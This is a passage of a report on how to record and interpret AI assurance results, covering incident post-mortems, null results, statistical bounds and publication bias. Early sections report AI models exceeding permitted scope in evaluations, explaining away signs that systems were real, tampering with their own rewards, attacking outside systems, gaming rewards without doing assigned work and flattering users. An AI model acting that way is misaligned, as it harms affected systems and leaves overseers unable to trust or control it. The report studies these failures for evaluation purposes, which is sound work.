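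Anthropic's explanation of the incidents had changed by September. In July, it judged that they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Six weeks later, it attributed them partly to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. A library should keep both versions, with their dates, so that anyone who relied on the July version can see what changed.

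| Check | Fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration of the test environment | Application | Neither company verified that the environment was closed |
| Monitoring able to stop a run | Missing check | Anthropic did not have it in place for these evaluations |
| Audits of the models before release | Technique or missing check | They did not warn of misbehaviour this severe |
| Review of training environments | Overridden warning, with an unproven link to the incidents | Staff sometimes dismissed correct alerts as false alarms |

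The entry on audits could be recorded as a miss or as a missing check. Anthropic explains that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. That suggests a missing check. But anyone can turn a miss into a missing check by narrowing the audit's claim afterwards. If Anthropic had presented the audit as a general search for dangerous behaviour, the library should count a miss. This is another reason to fill in the "claim tested" field before the result is known.

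Training environments are exercises in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic suspects that flaws in some of them contributed to the incidents, and reports that flawed environments stayed in use longer than necessary because reviewers mistakenly dismissed problems with them.

Changes that Anthropic announced on 31 August require its outside evaluators to commit to verifying before every evaluation that the environment is isolated as intended, and to confirming that the task can be solved within the permitted scope. The evaluators must also state the limits as instructions, because a description of the environment may be false. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the model goes beyond those limits. A case record for any evaluation of this kind should include who verified the set-up and when.

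Most of this evidence comes from the company whose tests failed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active, how the model's reasoning developed, and whether the cause lay in its training.

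A record based on an outside investigation still needs to note the investigation's limits. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI restricted METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack to one week of a two-month episode. A check with no failures listed in such a report may have failed in a week the inquiry didn't cover.

### What post-mortems leave out

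Even a perfect set of post-mortems could not give a technique's success rate, because investigators write them only about failures that somebody noticed. Suppose a library holds ten post-mortems of systems cleared by a bias audit and two of systems cleared by a free toolkit. If companies had used the audit on 2,000 systems and the toolkit on 50, the known failures would come to 0.5% of uses for the audit and 4% for the toolkit, even though the audit had more failures in total. These percentages are not miss rates, which would require counting all the flawed systems each technique examined, including those whose flaws never came to light.

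Some flaws are also much easier to notice than others. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the problem was clear within days. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision and can't compare it with others, so a biased sifting model could run for years without an incident. A library built from post-mortems will therefore over-represent conspicuous flaws. METR's collection of cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions has the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* cautions that there may be much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

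Searching all the records of a system's use, as Anthropic did, reduces the problem. Its first search found six runs among 141,006, which would suggest a rate of about one in 23,500, but it missed some relevant transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Checking for the known incidents is a useful test of the search, but it cannot reveal an incident that both searches missed.

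Successes are even harder to count. When a check stops a bad release, there is no harm to investigate and usually no report. Teams can log these catches as they happen. For example, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training in February 2026 after noticing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned work. A log entry for a case like this shows that monitoring found something, but not what would have happened without it.

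Testing whether a safeguard prevented worse incidents requires removing it under controlled conditions. Anthropic suspected that its quality control of training environments had prevented such incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulated tests, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the claim that filtering out such environments helps, but because the model was trained only on the worst 80, the result probably overstates how much harm filtering prevents in a normal training run.

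## Recording a result that shows no effect

Many cases show no effect, and people record them as "it did not work" whatever the reason. That phrase can describe five different events, which justify very different conclusions.

| What happened | Example from the recruitment company | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **The technique missed a known flaw** | The auditor clears a copy of the model with a planted preference for one area | The technique can miss this flaw; how often depends on how many flaws it faced |
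| **It found nothing, and nobody knows whether there was anything to find** | An audit of the live model reports no bias | The flaw is less likely than before, by an amount that depends on the technique's error rates |
| **A mitigation made no measurable difference** | Retraining leaves the gap in pass rates about the same | Large effects are unlikely if the test was big enough; small ones remain possible |
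| **Nobody could carry out the technique** | The vendor refuses to give the auditor access | The technique needs access that some vendors withhold; its accuracy remains unknown |
| **The test was broken** | A script that should have shuffled the postcodes left them unchanged | Nothing about the technique until somebody repairs the test and repeats it |

An undetected flaw counts as a miss only if the technique gave a verdict. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested tools that look for weak assumptions in studies of climate policy, using 11 planted flaws. A keyword search found 2, and a pipeline of language models found 8 and abstained on the other 3. Recording those 3 as misses would suggest that the pipeline had approved the flawed passages, when it had left them for a person to judge.

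A broken test is harder to spot because it still produces numbers. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examined an AI judge used in production to grade a system that turns questions into database queries. It measured the judge's agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.42 on a random sample and 0.04 on a set chosen to include many disagreements. In that harder set, the judge wrongly flagged 77.1% of the answers that people had accepted. If a team used such a judge to test a mitigation, false flags could make a real improvement look like no effect.

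### How much a zero rules out

Suppose the company plants ten flaws and a technique finds none of them. The technique is clearly poor, but its true detection rate need not be zero. If it found 20% of such flaws in the long run, it would still miss all ten about 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times is 0.107). Statisticians usually look for the highest rate that would produce such a run at least 5% of the time:

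upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a technique misses all ten flaws it is tested on, the 95% one-sided upper bound on its detection rate is about 26%. At any higher rate, ten misses in a row would happen less than one time in 20. The result supports recording that the technique probably finds no more than about a quarter of flaws of this kind, but not that it never finds them.

The same formula applies when a safeguard blocks every attack in a test. If it blocks all 60 attacks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. In larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer as the formula. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

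*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful answers. It uses a benchmark of 520 harmful requests and compares two possible models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to give no harmful answers, so someone who began with even odds would end up 93% sure of having the safer model. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, and the same person would end up 57% sure. A clean result is therefore strong evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones, so the record should state which rate the testers hoped to rule out.

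These calculations work only if testers know what they are counting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers types of failure that have not yet appeared. A classic way to estimate the chance of finding a new type is to count the types that have appeared exactly once. If testers review 3,000 sessions and 30 types of failure appear in one session each, the chance that the next session contains a new type is about 30 ÷ 3,000, or 1%. The paper's method gives an upper bound on this chance that holds no matter when testers stop. But testers still have to recognise each failure, so counting will not help an auditor whose method cannot detect a whole type of bias.

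### Why 60 prompts may count as 11

The formula for the bound treats every trial as independent. Test items rarely are, because testers often write a few scenarios and then reword them. If a safeguard blocks one version of an attack, it will probably block the others too. A common correction is

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where n is the number of items, m is the number in each group of related items and r is how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Take 60 prompts made by rewording six scenarios ten times each. If r is 0.5, they count as about 11 independent prompts, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 5% to about 24%. Unfortunately, a clean sheet provides no way to estimate r, since every result is the same. Testers have to take it from earlier tests in which some items failed, or count only the scenarios.

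*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested whether an evaluation procedure would wrongly accept a signal from any of 20 components that had none. The procedure made no false acceptances, so the upper bound on its false acceptance rate was 13.9%, below the 20% limit set in advance. Counting each component separately under different conditions gave 0 false acceptances in 54 and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive and bases its conclusion on the more cautious result from the 20 components.

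Repeated runs can mislead in the same way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports from three runs that two set-ups performed equivalently, but also states that the runs differ only through server randomness and are not independent samples. Such runs can show that a score is stable on the questions tested, but not that it would hold on new ones.

### Power and the smallest effect worth detecting

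Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Suppose the company's model wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and a mitigation would cut that to 10%. With 50 qualified applicants for each version of the model, a standard test has only about a 30% chance of detecting the improvement. With 200 for each version, the chance is about 80%. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a cut from 20% to 18%, the company would need about 6,000 for each version.

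The company should therefore expect a null result from the test with 50 applicants even if the mitigation halves the error rate. To know whether the test was big enough, someone has to decide, preferably before seeing the data, the smallest effect that would matter for the decision the test will inform. Liu and colleagues compared two replacement judges, whose kappas were 0.72 and 0.71, and say that 96 examples were too few to separate them. They chose the one that costs about 1/300 as much per call, because the saving meant they did not need to prove that the two were equally good.

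Planned power matters less once the results are in, because a confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. A wide interval around zero means that the data fit both no effect and a sizeable one.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. An equivalence test instead requires the testers to show that the true difference lies within a margin they choose, such as 5 percentage points. In the standard procedure, called two one-sided tests, they test separately whether the difference is above the lower limit and below the upper one. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

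| 90% interval for the difference, in points | Verdict with a margin of ±5 |
|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | Equivalent |
| +1 to +4 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| −8 to +12 | Inconclusive |
| +6 to +14 | A difference that matters |

The result in the second row occurs in practice, though it looks contradictory. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared two models on a five-point rating scale with a margin of ±0.25. The interval ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so it excluded zero but lay inside the margin. This is almost unavoidable with enough data. With more than 11,000 paired trials, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), even an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant.

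The value of an equivalence claim depends on how well its margin is chosen. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a margin of 5 points on the grounds that the groups of models being distinguished were 30 to 48 points apart, and also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

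Someone who chooses the equivalence margin after seeing the data can make almost any result count as equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) set no margins in advance, so it reports only the size of effect that each test excludes. Where that size is too large to be reassuring, as in one replication with a margin of ±0.427, it calls the result "inconclusive rather than null". A library should do the same when contributors send in old results with no margin.

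### A trial that found neither uplift nor its absence

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of how AI models affect practical laboratory work. The trial tested AI models rather than an assurance technique, but its result would pose the same difficulty for a library. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Assessors did not know who was in which group. The main measure was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

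Four of the 77 with AI succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time. This is not the probability that AI made no difference.

Recording this result as "no uplift" would misreport it, because the interval includes both a fall of three-quarters in the success rate and a rise to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded that the trial lost most of its statistical power. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.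 Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The research team acknowledges in its summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

Press reports can omit this uncertainty even when they are accurate. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* states that the models provided "no significant uplift", which is correct in the statistical sense, but many readers will take "significant" to mean "important". Hong and colleagues write that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, which is a stronger claim than the interval supports.

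Recording the result as "uplift" would also be wrong. The evidence for uplift comes mainly from a model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards, pooling all five tasks in the trial to make up for the low success rates. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibility that AI makes success less likely, and the estimate is for one typical task, whereas the main outcome required three. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, and on one of them the difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one significant result is weak evidence.

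In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's result. The median predictions were a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. The trial is strong evidence against the 27% prediction, because 4 successes in 77 gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. It did not rule out the 2.25-fold increase from AI that the predictions implied, so much of the surprise was about how hard the tasks were.

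Parry and colleagues also asked respondents what future result would change their minds. If AI raised success from 5% to 25%, the respondents' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Asking this is a sensible way to find the smallest effect that matters. By that standard the trial was informative, because a fivefold increase lies well outside its interval, but it was much less so for a reader who would worry about a doubling.

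The correct entry keeps the main outcome apart from the later model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim tested** | Access to AI models raises the share of novices who complete three core laboratory tasks |
| **System and version** | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI available between June and August 2025, without safety classifiers |
| **Technique, version and settings** | Pre-registered randomised trial; blind assessment; four hours of training in AI use for everyone |
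| **Access and effort** | 39 four-hour sessions; $1.9 million |
| **Comparison method** | Internet access without AI models |
| **Source of ground truth** | Assessment of participants' work against set criteria |
| **Result with its denominator** | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Inconclusive about a doubling; a fivefold increase is unlikely. Later model, typical single task: ratio 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
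| **Who ran it and who paid** | Active Site, a non-profit, with co-authors from elsewhere; grants from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation |
| **What somebody decided** | Of 65 forecasters asked again, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it |
| **Date for review** | Overdue, because newer models are available |

The review date matters because the models changed so fast. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The setting also matters, because *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found substantial uplift for novices who worked on a computer. Readers should not assume that the laboratory result applies to computer work.

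Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They also recoded one intermediate step. The original coding had counted participants as successful if the right choice was among several they had made. Counting only what participants finally used reduced the number who could have gone on to succeed from 56 to 29. The main outcome did not change, but the likely explanation did, since more of the failures came before the hands-on stage. The reanalysis was possible because the research team had kept the raw records.

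### Five ways a test can manufacture its result

Hong and colleagues' result is uncertain, but nothing suggests the trial was broken. It can be hard to tell whether an automated test is broken. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own attempt to check five safety benchmarks with two small open-weight models. Their method edits a benchmark's questions and measures how much the score changes. Rewording a question should affect the score little, and changing what it asks about should usually affect it more. They found five kinds of failure in their attempt, each of which could have produced a believable finding.

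| Failure | What happened in their pipeline | What a reader would have believed |
|---|---|---|
| **Edits that changed nothing** | On two benchmarks, the scoring program never read one type of edit | The model is perfectly stable |
| **Faulty reading of answers** | A text-matching rule could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong | The model is poor, or sensitive to wording |
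| **Unfaithful scoring** | The program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct one | A score of 0.99 shows excellent fairness |
| **Broken pairing** | The analysis resampled original and edited questions separately, so it lost the link between them | The uncertainty is larger or smaller than it really is |
| **Misread measure** | The measure rewarded models for changing their answers, even on a benchmark where a fair model should not | A fair model and a broken benchmark look the same |

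Two of these problems can directly produce a false null result. If an edit never reaches the scoring program, the score cannot change, and the measured effect will be exactly zero. Li and colleagues caused another exact zero while fixing this first problem. Their new program checked only the 50 most likely next words, which usually did not include the two words it needed. They noticed the error only when they inspected the raw scores. An effect of exactly zero should therefore make a library's staff suspicious.

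None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark produced a confirmed finding. Three were ineligible, three relied on scoring that nobody had validated, two failed a numerical check, and two were exploratory. Confirmation required six checks, two of which Li and colleagues had proposed but not carried out, so no combination could have passed. The result is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks are bad. Li and colleagues stress that this is a single case study and that nobody knows how common such failures are elsewhere.

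Other studies appear to have the same problem. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked its own pipeline for the same kinds of failure and disclosed a bug that had cut the number of conflicts it reported from 134 to 12. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) looked for 15 kinds of failure in cybersecurity benchmarks and recorded separately whether each was present and how much it changed the score. A library needs to record these separately too, because people can often confirm a bug without being able to measure its effect.

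Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every bug, with eight fields per entry. They consider an entry useless unless it records how the error looked in the reported numbers and how much the fix changed the result.

### When a weak attempt looks like a weak method

A test can run without a bug and still make a technique look ineffective because the technique was used poorly. In AuditBench, described earlier, text completion did not help when the agent wrote its own prompts but helped a lot when a second model wrote them. Someone who had tried only the first arrangement would have recorded a failure.

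People's experience can matter as much. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) gave everyone the same auditing tool. Users with more experience of AI found more failures in a question-answering system, but experience made no clear difference when auditing a sentiment classifier. So a library can't apply one correction for inexperience to every case.

We can use Kaur's argument about evidence to calculate how little we learn from a weak attempt. Suppose a skilled red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, someone who began with even odds should put the chance that the model is unsafe at 10%. A careless team might break only 10% of unsafe models and 1% of safe ones. If that team fails, the chance is still about 48%, although both teams would submit the same entry, "no harmful behaviour found".

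The laboratory trial raises a similar question. METR points out in its post that such trials measure the model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, and that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. Better-trained users might have done better. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did better on the one task they could analyse this way.

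A technique's developer can try to excuse any null result by naming a setting that the testers did not try. Testers can guard against this with a positive control, in which they first use the technique on a case where it is known to work. Reproducing the earlier success weakens the developer's objection, while failing to reproduce it means that the null result may come from the testers' own set-up. The testers should also agree beforehand how much time to spend and how many settings to try, and apply the same limits to the rival method. A developer who still objects can submit another record with better settings, which the library should keep beside the original.

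### A checklist for admitting a null result

A null result that falls short on some of these points may still belong in the library, provided that staff label it inconclusive or the test broken. Turning it away would add to the shortage of recorded failures. Before admitting one as evidence against a technique, staff should ask the contributor to:

1. Say which of the five events occurred, and list abstentions separately from misses.
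2. State the claim and the smallest effect that would matter, with the date on which somebody set it.
3. Give the number of trials, how many were independent, and how the rest were related.
4. Report a bound or confidence interval. Use "equivalent" only if the interval fits inside a margin chosen beforehand.
5. Give the power to detect the smallest effect that matters.
6. Show that the same people and set-up could detect a known flaw or reproduce a known success.
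7. Confirm from raw outputs that each change reached the system, and explain any effect of exactly zero.
8. Check the scoring against human labels on a random sample.
9. Record the testers' experience, hours and settings tried, and the same for the comparison method.
10. Attach the log of bugs and changes of plan, including when each change happened and what it did to the result.
11. Name the versions tested and keep the raw records, so that somebody can recode them later.

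## Why failures go unreported and how to collect them

Even with a good submission form and careful rules for null results, a case library will mislead people if contributors submit successes more readily than failures. Researchers call this publication bias when whole studies go unpublished, and outcome reporting bias when authors publish a study but report its results selectively. Both are hard to measure because researchers can't count results they haven't seen. The clearest measurement comes from medicine, where a regulator holds a complete list of studies.

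### What a complete list reveals

A company seeking to sell a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including the failures. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what journals published about them.

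The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that suggested success, and 3 were published as failures. A reader of every article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials (94%), while the FDA's files showed 38 in 74 (51%). The published effects were also 32% larger overall than those in the full set.

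Psychology has no such regulator, but it does have registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results before anyone knows them. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 standard papers. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Selective publication is a plausible cause of the gap, but probably not the only one. Researchers may save riskier ideas for registered reports, and those who choose the format may already be more careful.

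Machine learning has no equivalent of the FDA's files, and the best substitute found for this report is a study of one small subfield. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research that aims to use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard methods do. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample of articles that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones.

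A lack of reported failures could mean that the methods work, not that anybody hid bad results. To check, McGreivy and Hakim compared 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method on speed or cost with 60 articles on a technique that specialists already know to be slower than standard methods for these problems. If authors reported speed regardless of the result, both groups would mention it about equally often. But 80% of the first group made the comparison in the abstract, against 8% of the second. Only 12% of the second group made it anywhere in the article.

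Many of the claimed successes were also doubtful. Of the 76 articles, 60 compared the new method with a weak baseline, such as a standard solver set to be far more accurate, and therefore slower, than necessary. When McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, the standard method did better in seven.

They describe all this as evidence of reporting bias rather than proof, and it covers a single subfield. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) found no such bias in a different check. It examined 1,122 cases in which an AI method might replace an existing one, and authors were no more likely to give figures for computing cost when the AI method had won (p = 0.814). But the test covers only published cases and one kind of omission, so authors who report cost candidly may still leave their failures unpublished.

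### What selective reporting does to a library

Suppose that people use a technique 100 times and it succeeds in 40. Contributors submit 80% of the successes, which makes 32 records, and 20% of the 60 failures, which makes 12. The library then holds 44 records, of which 32 are successes, so the technique appears to work 73% of the time. In general,

apparent success rate = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

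where p is the true success rate, a is the share of successes that people submit and b is the share of failures. Only the ratio of a to b matters. If ten times as many people use the technique and submit records at the same rates, the library will hold 440 records and still show 73%. A bigger library would only make the wrong figure look more reliable.

| Contributors submit successes | Apparent rate when the true rate is 40% |
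|---|---|
| As often as failures | 40% |
| Twice as often | 57% |
| Four times as often | 73% |
| Eight times as often | 84% |

The bias can also reverse a comparison. Suppose outside testers report every use of a rival technique, which succeeds 60% of the time. A reader who compares that with the first technique's reported 73% will choose the worse technique.

The submission rates in this example are invented, but real publication rates are available for some medical trials. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* added 31 newer trials to the original 74 antidepressant trials. Journals had published 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones. At those rates, a technique that works 40% of the time would appear to work 58% of the time.

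That calculation assumes that every published failure is reported as a failure. In the antidepressant data, 10 of the 25 published negative trials were reported as positive, because their reports left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. If contributors to a library did the same, the apparent rate would rise from 58% to about 75%. Mislabelled failures would distort the rate about as much as unreported ones, so a library has to check contributors' claims as well as seek missing records.

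### Why people keep quiet

The most obvious cause is that vendors describe their own products, as they did in all seven of the UK portfolio entries examined earlier. Similarly, *GardenBench* (2026) argues that AI developers can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and leave the others undisclosed. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because they rarely have a second party's score to check against the first. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected public results for 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of them.

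Contracts can also keep failures from being reported. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) calls an auditor who has a contract with the client a "second party" and one who doesn't a "third party". By that definition, the recruitment company's outside auditor is a second party, and the contract may decide whether anybody else sees the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced AI usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. It also reports that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Readers of a published assessment often cannot tell whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

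Confidentiality can also stop assurance work before there is a failure to report. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that firms may refuse to give auditors information for commercial reasons, or because they don't realise what risks their systems pose. A library should record these refusals too. An audit that never started for lack of access is one of the five kinds of null result, and the next buyer would want to know how often this happens.

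A written record of a failure may also end up in court. If the recruitment company records that its audit missed a bias against one area, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the record to argue that the company knew its checks were unreliable. There is little direct evidence that this risk deters people from recording failures, which is unsurprising, because a company that keeps quiet on legal advice seldom says so. Lawsuits can also punish concealment. In a follow-up to the antidepressant study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) list lawsuits among the pressures that may have made drug companies more open. A company is more likely to fear being sued for concealment if it expects the failure to come out anyway.

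Some people worry that reporting failures will help attackers. The roadmap notes that firms without a clear list of what an auditor needs may fear sharing too much and putting their systems at risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that similar worries may explain why developers leave out example test questions, but this is a guess about their motives. The worry is reasonable for some records, but it is a poor reason to withhold a bias audit's miss rate, which would be of little use to an attacker.

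Companies may also see little to gain from explaining an embarrassing failure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft announced in February 2023. Microsoft never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind its notorious behaviour, although one could have helped other researchers substantially. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, by contrast, gave enough detail for outsiders to examine the company's checks one at a time.

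Academic researchers have their own incentives to leave failures unreported. McGreivy and Hakim write that prestigious venues favour positive results, and that careers in scientific machine learning depend on the presumption that the tools will be useful. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) says that authors may drop negative results even from a paper with a positive one, for fear of devaluing it. It also says that grant proposals fare better if they build on "encouraging results".

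Many failures never reach a journal. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study by Franco and colleagues of publicly funded social science experiments in the US, which found that researchers had never written up roughly two-thirds of the null results. Writing up an abandoned attempt takes days of unpaid work. Commercial auditors have even less reason to do it, because they can't bill clients for the time and would be disclosing their mistakes to competitors.

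### Registering a test before its result

Registration gives a library a list of attempts recorded before their results were known, like the one the FDA has. Each entry can be short, giving the claim, the technique, the kind of system, the date, and the result that would count as failure. Registration does not force anybody to report the result, but it lets readers see which results are missing.

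In the earlier example, suppose that all 100 uses had been registered. The library's staff would know of 32 successes, 12 failures and 56 missing results. The true success rate must then lie between 32% (if all the missing uses failed) and 88% (if they all succeeded). The staff can narrow this wide range without contacting everybody, by picking 14 of the 56 at random and telephoning until they get an answer for each. On average they would find 2 successes and 12 failures, which suggests that 8 of the 56 succeeded. Adding those 8 to the 32 known successes gives 40%, the true rate. A sample of 14 is small, but in this example the estimate would nearly always fall between 32% and 48%, far closer to the true rate than the 73% calculated from the submitted records.

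Medicine has the longest record of whether registration works. The US government opened a public register of trials in 2000, leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials and report basic results. Turner and colleagues later examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials. They published 7 of the 15 negative trials as negative (47%, compared with 11% for older antidepressants). Six negative trials never appeared, and authors combined the other two into a single article with a positive conclusion.

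Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but acknowledge that bad publicity and lawsuits might have achieved much of it anyway. The rules were also poorly enforced. By the time of their study, the government had left more than $5 billion in fines uncollected, and many journals were still publishing trials registered late or not at all.

Late registration would be an even bigger problem in AI. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals, so it is difficult to run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer can run a benchmark in an afternoon, look at the score, and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a similar practice, in which researchers change their hypothesis after seeing the data and present the new one as the original.

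The best defence is for someone other than the tester to record the test, at a step every test must go through. An auditor needs access to the recruitment company's model, so the company could register the audit on the day it grants access. An organiser that pairs testers with systems, as Singapore's did in its pilot, has the full list before any test begins and could publish how many pairs never produced a case study. Neither arrangement covers tests that a developer runs on its own model. For those, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* proposes that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial rise in risk. This would at least make it harder to reinterpret a bad result later.

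Registration alone probably does less than a promise to publish. Schäfer and Schwarz compared psychology papers in 2019 and found that 64% of results were positive in papers with a registered plan, compared with 79% in the others. Scheel and colleagues found a much larger gap for registered reports, although the two studies measured it differently.

### Judging a study before its result

More than 300 journals offer registered reports, most of them in the life and social sciences. McGreivy and Hakim want machine learning journals and conferences to do the same. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) adds that, because computing is expensive, researchers should particularly value criticism they receive before paying for an experiment.

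The main drawback is that reviewing the plan typically delays the start of the work by several months, and nobody will wait that long to test a model before its release. The format suits questions that will still matter in a year, such as which of two auditing methods finds more planted flaws.

A quicker variant is better suited to a library. At least 13 journals, mainly in psychology and management, let authors submit a finished study for review with the results hidden. Authors can still choose which studies to submit, but reviewers cannot favour positive results. A library's staff could likewise read the claim, the system, the comparison method and the source of ground truth, and decide whether to admit the record before seeing the result.

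### Places to publish a failure

Machine learning researchers can already present unexpected negative results at the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) cites these workshops and argues that such work should become an established part of the field. In 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the main conferences add a track for refutations and critiques, where researchers could challenge claims in papers those conferences had accepted.

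The workshops suit people whose own idea did not work, while a refutations track would suit people who found a fault in somebody else's. A library badly needs refutations, because the vendor of a technique is unlikely to refute it. But refutations take a lot of work. McGreivy and Hakim, whose expertise was in fluid mechanics, had to build stronger rival methods to recheck ten articles.

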